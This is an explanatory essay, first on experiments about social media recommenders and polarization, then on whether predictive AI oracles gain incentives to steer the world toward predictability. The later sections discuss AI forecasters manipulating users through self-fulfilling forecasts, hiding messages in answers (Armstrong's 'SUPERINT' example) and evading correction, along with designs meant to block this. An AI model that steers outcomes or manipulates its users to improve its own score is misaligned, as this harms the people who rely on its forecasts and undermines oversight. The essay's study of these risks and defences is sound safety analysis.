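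*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) is the longest of these reranking experiments. For six months during the 2024 election, it gave 9,386 people either the normal feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit or one of five alternative rankings. Four of the five aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth added news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 points out of 100. A broader index of affective polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations, a quarter the size of the shift in policy views on X.

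### Separating the algorithm from the viewer's choices

Someone who watches a lot of partisan videos may have gone looking for them. Researchers can't separate this from the influence of recommendations using viewing records alone, so they have to vary either the recommendations or the viewer.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and changed its recommendations in four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three experiments, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each next video from four options. A balanced menu offered two videos from each side, while a slanted menu offered three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other.

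The slanted menu raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share for conservatives by 12 points. It hardly changed their beliefs, as the few significant effects were 0.05 or less on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). A fourth experiment showed people increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage, which had no more effect than a sequence of videos that stayed equally extreme. The sessions lasted only 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from longer exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

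This experiment also shows how polarized exposure can make viewers look more predictable. A viewer who chose at random would pick a video from the same side half the time with the balanced menu and three quarters of the time with the slanted one. The uncertainty about the side would fall from 0.25 to 0.19, although nobody's tastes had changed. But the chance of picking any particular video would still be one in four, so a recommender that forecasts clicks on individual videos would gain nothing.

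*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) varies how the viewer chooses videos. Each bot first replayed the viewing history of a real YouTube user. One bot then kept watching what that user had watched, while the others each followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the top video in the sidebar or picking one from the homepage at random. The difference between the first bot and the others shows what the user's own choices add to the recommendations.

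The bots that relied on recommendations had a more moderate diet than the real users, especially compared with heavy consumers of partisan videos. If a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting that history within about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences.

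Other audits suggest a larger role for the algorithm. Liu and colleagues describe one in which Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and found that YouTube directed right-wing accounts to ideologically extreme videos. But the videos became only slightly more extreme along a chain of recommendations.

Bots can show what an algorithm recommends, but not whether it changes opinions, because bots have none. The histories they replay also partly result from earlier recommendations. If YouTube had helped make someone partisan in 2017, researchers using bots would count that partisanship as the person's own preference.

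### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | Policy views more conservative, no change in affective polarization |
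| *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* | Hostile posts moved up or down | 1 week | Feelings toward the other party colder or warmer by about 2 points |
| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | Alternative rankings | 6 months | Party ratings 1.5 points closer |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted menu instead of balanced | 23 minutes | Almost none |

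Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since a one-week experiment found an effect and two three-month experiments didn't. Sample size doesn't explain it either. Nyhan and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a change in affective polarization of 0.019 standard deviations, which is smaller than the 0.03 change that the alternative rankings produced.

A better explanation is that the studies changed different kinds of content. Moving like-minded sources down the feed only reduced the share of uncivil posts from 3.15% to 2.81%, whereas the reranking experiment on X selected posts for their hostility. X's own algorithm also increased the share of entertainment posts by 9 percentage points, which may have offset the effect of any extra hostile posts.

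Whether users have already been exposed to a recommender also affects what an experiment can show. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments that remove a feature to asking long-time users of a language-learning app to stop for a week. They would lose almost none of their fluency, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. The accounts that people kept following on X are an example of such a lasting effect. People who have just left a recommender are therefore a poor held-out group for evaluating it, because it still influences their behaviour.

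Experiments on individuals also miss effects that pass between people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook let users tell their friends that they had voted, which produced about 60,000 additional votes among the users who saw the message and another 280,000 through their friends. A comparison of individual users would have found less than a fifth of the total. Effects between people can also weaken or reverse the direct effect, so results for individuals don't even set a lower limit on the effect on society.

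Finally, creators may change what they produce. If a feed promotes angry posts, writers have a reason to write more of them, and these posts also reach people with chronological feeds. An experiment that changes the feed for a few thousand people leaves that incentive in place, so both groups see posts written for the old algorithm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design holds the supply of videos largely fixed. Platforms also change quickly. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Munger notes that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, so the 2020 experiment describes a product that no longer exists.

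### Engagement and prediction

Experiments on Twitter and X suggest that ranking by engagement promotes hostile posts, which make people dislike their opponents more. But different teams tested these two steps. When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's whole algorithm, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations and affective polarization stayed the same. The algorithm's overall effect on how people feel about their opponents may therefore be small, at least over seven weeks.

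A political slant may also have a cause other than engagement. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* calculated what TikTok's recommendations would have looked like if they had followed only measures such as views, likes and shares, to check whether the Republican skew it found was simply due to Republican videos being more popular. This check can't rule out engagement completely, because TikTok may predict each user's response from data that outsiders can't see.

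A platform can reduce hostility without losing much engagement. Under the alternative rankings, people's active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Reducing like-minded content on Facebook had no significant effect on the time people spent there.

None of these experiments measured prediction loss, so a polarizing feed in any of them is not evidence that the platform predicted its users better. The closest measurements are the engagement rates that Nyhan and colleagues recorded. When people saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, they became more likely to respond to each one and less likely to respond to each post from opposing sources. If responses are rare, this made responses to like-minded sources harder to predict and responses to opposing sources easier to predict, so the overall loss could have risen or fallen.

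Platforms could find out by fitting a separate forecasting model to each group, as in the earlier experiment on recommendations in general. At the end of an experiment like the one on X, they would insert the same random sample of political posts into everyone's feed and compare the models' losses on those posts. They could then check the accounts people followed, their opinions and their ratings of the parties to see which kind of polarization, if any, came with a gain in predictability.

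## Judging whether powerful predictive AI would make the world more predictable

Recommenders forecast narrow things, such as whether someone will click. Some AI safety researchers worry about future systems that could forecast almost anything and that many people would trust. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* discusses *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. It warns that judging them on accuracy gives them an incentive to use their answers to make the world more predictable.

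The argument has five premises:

1. Developers score the system on outcomes that its outputs affect.
2. Training or selection gives it credit for that effect.
3. Its influence on the outcomes is large.
4. Its influence can bring about states of the world that are easier to predict.
5. Nothing blocks it from doing so.

If any premise fails, the system might still make some outcomes more predictable, but only by accident or to a small extent. The premises tend to hold or fail together. For example, a forecaster that millions of people trust has more influence, and its developers have more live results to train on. If each of the five premises had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 17%. Because they tend to hold together, the chance would be higher.

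### What an accurate forecaster can still gain

The case for worrying gets stronger as forecasters improve. Learning can remove only the part of the loss that comes from the forecaster's errors. Once a forecaster is nearly as accurate as possible, almost all the remaining loss comes from uncertainty in the outcomes themselves, and only changing the outcomes can reduce it.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and its feedback strength is 0.01, so the forecast barely affects the outcome. If the forecast is 50%, raising it by one point cuts the error by 0.0019 and the uncertainty by only 0.00002, so the reward for learning is almost a hundred times the reward for steering. If the forecast is only 0.1 points too low, correcting it cuts the error by 0.000001 and the uncertainty by 0.000002. The reward for learning has almost vanished and is now half the reward for steering, which is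 as large per point as before.

But irreducible uncertainty depends on what the forecaster can observe, so better data could still lower the loss without any steering. The gain from steering may also be tiny. In this example, the best possible exaggeration lowers a loss of 0.24 by about 0.000001. And the gain has no effect on a model whose training never responds to it.

### Training on text that already exists

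Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people have already written. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats such models as predictors of the world and examines how they would handle their own influence. A model's predictions have never affected its training text, so training does not reward it for steering outcomes. This is the main reason to doubt the second premise for systems trained this way.

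Hubinger and colleagues add that training doesn't discourage a model from steering outcomes either. The training text contains no cases where the model's prediction should have affected an outcome but didn't, so a model that takes its influence into account fits the text as well as one that ignores it. Which kind training produces depends on how the model generalises. A model could also learn to imitate the many people in the text who reason about the effects of their own forecasts.

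An earlier debate was about the same point. Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) describes a general prediction machine that might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that ordinary machine learning would not produce this behaviour. The machine's model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic, but the machine would treat that device like any other object. To find a forecast that stays true after publication, it would need to check each candidate forecast against the world's reaction to it, a step that ordinary prediction doesn't include.

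Commenters raised three objections:

- Hubinger argued that training favours simple models. A model that already contains the machinery for making predictions would reuse it to represent the Predict-O-Matic, and would in effect recognise itself.
- Lukas Finnveden argued that the answer depends on the data. On a fixed dataset, Maxwell's conclusion holds. If the machine makes predictions in the real world and training then rewards those that come true, models that find self-fulfilling forecasts will win.
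- A commenter called Bunthut argued that a machine need not recognise itself to steer. Suppose it believes that "the box on the desk" always makes the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. To predict the user's behaviour, it works out what the box will say and what the user will then do. The resulting forecast is correct, and it is also the one that leads to the most paperclips.

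Finnveden's objection is the most useful to an evaluator, because anyone with access to the training pipeline can check whether the data were fixed. The other two objections depend on what a model has learned internally, which is much harder to check.

### One answer at a time

A second reason for doubt is that many systems optimise each answer separately. Hubinger and colleagues call a predictor *myopic* if it makes each output the best prediction it can, instead of using early outputs to make later predictions easier. A myopic predictor has no incentive to turn the world into a giant computer to improve its predictions.

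By contrast, a system that maximises its long-term accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, gives this as an example of how even a system that only answers questions could be dangerous.

Myopia rules out plans that sacrifice accuracy now for easier questions later, but a myopic predictor can still steer outcomes through a single answer, since an exaggerated forecast can lower its own loss by influencing what happens. Hubinger and colleagues also note that such a predictor does best by choosing a self-fulfilling forecast whose outcome is almost certain once people have heard it.

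A myopic objective also does not guarantee a myopic system. In unit tests by Krueger and colleagues, selection produced learners that gave up immediate reward for later reward, although their objective counted only immediate reward. The distinction between myopic and non-myopic systems is even less clear when a system reasons in steps, because each step becomes an input to the next. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model uncertain about which step it is at might choose outputs that make other steps easier to predict.

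### When the data contain the model's influence

Training on fixed text stops being a safeguard once developers retrain on data the model has influenced. Vanessa Kosoy's comment on John_Maxwell's post describes a simple case. A machine estimates the probabilities of outcomes A and B from past outcomes, as if its announcements had no effect. It then announces A or B at random, according to those probabilities. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time. If it announces B, B always happens.

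Kosoy sketches a proof that the machine ends up always announcing B. Each announcement of A has a 1% chance of adding a B to the record, but an announcement of B never adds an A. Outcomes become perfectly predictable, even though training gave the machine no credit for influencing them.

The proof shows where this process ends but not how long it takes. If the machine refits only to the latest large batch of outcomes, the share of A falls by 1% each round and halves in about 70 rounds. If it weights all past outcomes equally, as Kosoy's machine does, each new outcome counts for less than the one before, and halving the share of A takes about 10³⁰ times as many outcomes as the machine started with.

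The result also requires B to be perfectly self-fulfilling. If announcing B led to B only 98% of the time, the share of A would settle at two thirds. A machine that ignores its own influence would then have an irreducible uncertainty of 0.22, close to the 0.25 of a fair coin.

Demski describes a more realistic loop in the same discussion. A person often does whatever the machine predicts they will do, if they understand how to do it. This makes their behaviour more regular, and retraining then favours the predictions that work best as suggestions. Demski argues that the machine and the person together search for a self-fulfilling forecast, even if the machine's learning algorithm does not.

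Selecting models by their live results goes further because it rewards influence directly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would forbid even the mildest form, in which developers save several versions of a model during training and release the one with the lowest error after deployment. This creates pressure to steer the world, even if developers trained every version on fixed data.

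### How AI forecasters learn and what people do with the answers

An AI forecaster can be a language model that reads recent documents and gives a probability for a question, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill by June. Its developers can train it on old questions or new ones. The difference matters if people use the answers before the questions resolve. For an event with an undisturbed probability of 60% and a feedback strength of 0.3, the main options are:

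| How the forecaster gets its score | What lowers the loss | Forecast it learns |
|---|---|---|
| On questions that resolved before training | Fitting the record | 60% |
| On new questions, with forecasts hidden until they resolve | Fitting the record | 60% |
| On new questions with public forecasts, by refitting to the outcomes | Fitting data it has influenced | 60% |
| On new questions with public forecasts, by keeping the version with the best live score | Accuracy and steering | 67.5% |

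The third figure depends on the response being linear in this example. If the response were like the one in the bank-run model, refitting could end at either of two self-fulfilling forecasts.

The answer to an old question may be in the model's training text, or a search may return an article written after the event. New questions avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet, which gives developers a reason to move down the table. Hiding the forecasts keeps them from influencing readers, but it also makes them useless to anyone who wanted them before the outcome was known.

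Whether training rewards steering also depends on how developers turn scores into updates. In one common method for training language models, the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If a forecaster makes eight forecasts, publishes one, and has all eight scored on the same outcome, a published forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict improves all eight scores, so it gets little credit for steering. Hudson's zero-sum scores work in the same way. If developers instead score only published forecasts and compare them across questions, training still rewards steering.

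*Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that researchers can score forecasters without using outcomes, by checking whether logically related forecasts agree. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and the government a 50% chance of keeping its majority. It also gives the bill a 90% chance of passing if the government keeps its majority and a 10% chance if the government loses it. The last three figures imply that the bill has a 50% chance of passing, which contradicts the 60% forecast.

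Nobody can improve a consistency score by influencing the vote. But forecasts can agree with each other and still be wrong, so scoring consistency can't completely replace scoring against outcomes. *Latent Coherence* also says that current frontier models don't receive this kind of training.

### How far a forecast can move events

A forecast's influence depends on what it predicts as well as how many people read it. A company's private forecast that a product will miss its deadline may have one reader, but if that reader can cancel the product, the forecast has great influence on the outcome. Wide use matters more for outcomes that depend on many people, such as prices. Competition among independent forecasters can weaken the incentive to steer outcomes, but ten forecasters behave like a monopolist if they use one underlying model and its developer selects versions by their pooled results.

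In the post *Predicting perverse donors*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong examines how far self-confirming forecasts can move outcomes. In his example, a donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the recipient to predict the donation. The donor then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction, within a range from zero to £2,000,000. The only accurate prediction is zero, and it results in no donation. If the donor adds £1 instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

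So the harm can be much larger than the gain in accuracy. Predicting zero reduces the error by £1 but costs the recipient £1 million. A forecaster that always predicts the last amount it saw would also end up at zero, with the amount falling by £1 each round.

The example requires the outcome to change by a full pound for every pound the forecast changes. If the donor moves only half of the way from £1,000,000 to the prediction and then subtracts £1, the accurate prediction is £999,998. If the donor moves 99% of the way, the accurate prediction is still £999,900. Armstrong also thinks such donors are implausible, because real donations usually come from settled plans that a forecast barely affects.

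Armstrong sees more danger in forecasts that suggest a new course of action. In one example, a company makes $100,000 a year, and a trusted AI forecasts zero profit for next year. The owner assumes the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, which makes the forecast true. A forecast of ten million dollars might instead lead the owner to put everything into the one risky project that could earn that much. Either forecast could be right on average, but closing the company makes the profit certain, so the forecast of zero has the lower expected squared loss.

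The most extreme example in the post is a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell "SUPERINT" when read as positions in the alphabet, and the owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence that will earn exactly that amount. Armstrong doesn't expect a system used only for ordinary stock forecasts to find anything like this suddenly. The worry is that the system would learn gradually, first discovering which everyday forecasts tend to confirm themselves and then getting better at influencing people.

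### Predictable states and the dark room

Hubinger and colleagues warn that highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones, noting that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Relying on people to reject forecasts that lead to bad outcomes is an unreliable safeguard, for two reasons. People judge complicated futures poorly, so they may accept forecasts that only look good. Even when they recognise a bad outcome, each person may gain by going along with the forecast. If a trusted forecaster says that a share price will fall, every shareholder does best by selling, although all of them would prefer the price to rise.

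Still, a forecaster gains only when the outcomes it is asked about become easier to predict. If the owner in Armstrong's example closes the company, next year's profit becomes certain, but what the owner and the employees do next becomes harder to predict. A forecaster scored only on company profits would benefit from such closures even if they made the rest of the world less predictable. Predictive AI would therefore make the *world* more predictable only if it answered questions about nearly everything or had a very long horizon.

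Such a system could also try to influence which questions users ask. Suppose half of its questions are about fair coins and half are about coins that land heads 90% of the time. With correct forecasts, its average loss is 0.17. If it persuaded users to ask only about the biased coins, its loss would fall to 0.09, even though the coins hadn't changed. Developers can detect this by scoring the system on a fixed list of questions.

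Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar problem about animals. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, living things act to minimise surprise. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection that, if this were true, every animal would find a dark, empty room and stay there, because nothing surprising happens in one.

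The standard answer, given for instance in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise is relative to what a creature expects. The surprise of being in a state s is −log m(s), where m(s) is the probability that the creature's own model gives to that state. If p is the distribution of states the creature actually experiences, its average surprise is

uncertainty of p + mismatch between p and m

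A dark room makes the first part zero but can make the second part very large. If a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 1%, its surprise is 4.6 at every moment it stays in the dark and 0.01 at every moment it stays in the light. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

This answer works only if the creature's expectations stay fixed, but a forecaster is supposed to revise its expectations. In the dark room, it would soon forecast darkness with near certainty, and the mismatch would disappear. That would leave only the uncertainty of p, which is zero in the dark room. So this answer doesn't solve the dark-room problem for an AI forecaster.

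A related answer treats some predictions as goals. Animals predict that they will be well fed and act to make this true. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, explain goals as predictions with high *precision*, meaning that the creature holds on to them firmly. Some are innate, while others come from habit or other people. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, call this answer elegant, but their original challenge remains, because a creature starving in a dark room could predict its growing hunger very well. On this account, it leaves only because it "predicts" being fed, which looks a lot like wanting to be fed.

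That answer could carry over to AI. Developers could give a forecaster fixed, favourable predictions, such as that people will stay alive and free, and it would then prefer those outcomes to a dull, empty world. But its forecasts about those outcomes would no longer reflect the evidence, and it would have goals, which the designers of a pure predictor wanted to avoid.

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) offers another answer to the dark room problem. A creature that minimises prediction error over the long term would leave the room out of curiosity, because exploring now improves its later predictions. An AI forecaster would have less reason to explore as its accuracy improved, because it would have less left to learn. Exploring also helps only a forecaster with a long horizon, and such a forecaster also benefits from planning to make the world simpler. Curiosity would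 therefore delay it from simplifying the world, but wouldn't remove its incentive to do so.

### Ways to block the route

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expect most oracles to have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers. They propose two designs to prevent this. One is the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which chooses from a short list of answers and so has little room for hidden messages. For example, the digits of the profit forecast £192,116,518,914.20 spell "SUPERINT" when read as positions in the alphabet, and rounding the forecast to the nearest billion would destroy the word. But a short list doesn't remove the incentive to steer outcomes, since even a choice between "yes" and "no" can start a bank run.

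A *counterfactual oracle* has no incentive to make outcomes easier to predict. Its developers withhold a random share of its answers, say 10%, and score only those. Withheld answers can't affect the outcomes, so the oracle scores best by answering honestly.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Suppose it forecasts a 70% chance of a traffic jam, and publishing that figure cuts the true chance to 40%. The forecast would have been correct if unpublished, but it is wrong for the drivers who read it. The design also requires the oracle to treat each answer separately, because otherwise it could use its published answers to make the withheld ones easier to predict.

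Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a trained model to predict a world where nobody reads its output, but they are generally pessimistic about this approach. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might predict that something strange has happened in that world, perhaps that a deceptive AI has taken over. Other AI systems might also predict the model's output and act on it, so the output could affect the world even if no person read it. They conclude that avoiding these problems would probably require the model to predict a world with no powerful AI at all.

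The proposal by Bengio and colleagues is called *Scientist AI*. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes it, the system estimates the probability that a statement is true, using theories that it has built from fixed data. Four features are meant to prevent steering:

- The training objective depends only on the data and the starting assumptions, not on events in the real world.
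- Each question has one correct probability, so the system can't choose among several answers according to their effects. Developers must reject contradictory questions, for which any answer would count as correct.
- Users can ask what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans difficult.

The paper's fifth argument is that simpler theories start with a higher probability. Each extra bit needed to describe a hidden agenda halves a theory's prior probability, so ten bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. This gives less protection if the hidden agenda also helps to explain the data.

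The 2026 paper, from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, defines the first feature precisely. It calls training *consequence-invariant* if no step rewards, ranks or selects a predictor because of what happens after deployment. The developers may add later events to the dataset for a future training run, even events that earlier forecasts influenced. Training on those events is a form of retraining, but the system would model a published forecast as one cause of what followed, whereas Kosoy's machine ignored its own effect.

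Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers are small but doesn't measure them. It also gives only requirements for some parts of the system, including the part that separates facts from claims.

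The bound covers harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. Steering can happen without either, because a single accurate forecast can cause a bank run. When several forecasts would confirm themselves, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a separate program, the *scaffold*, which follows explicit rules that people can audit. In the bank-run example, it could publish the 10% forecast instead of the 90% one because a run does more harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead, using a rule with almost no adjustable parts. A safety check could then use the highest probability of harm in the set to decide whether to publish, withhold or defer.

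No developer acting alone can block every route by which forecasters are selected for steering outcomes. Suppose one company trains its forecaster in a consequence-invariant way and a rival selects versions by live results. If steering gives the rival's forecaster a lower loss, customers who compare track records will choose it, so the market will select for steering even though the first company's training did not.
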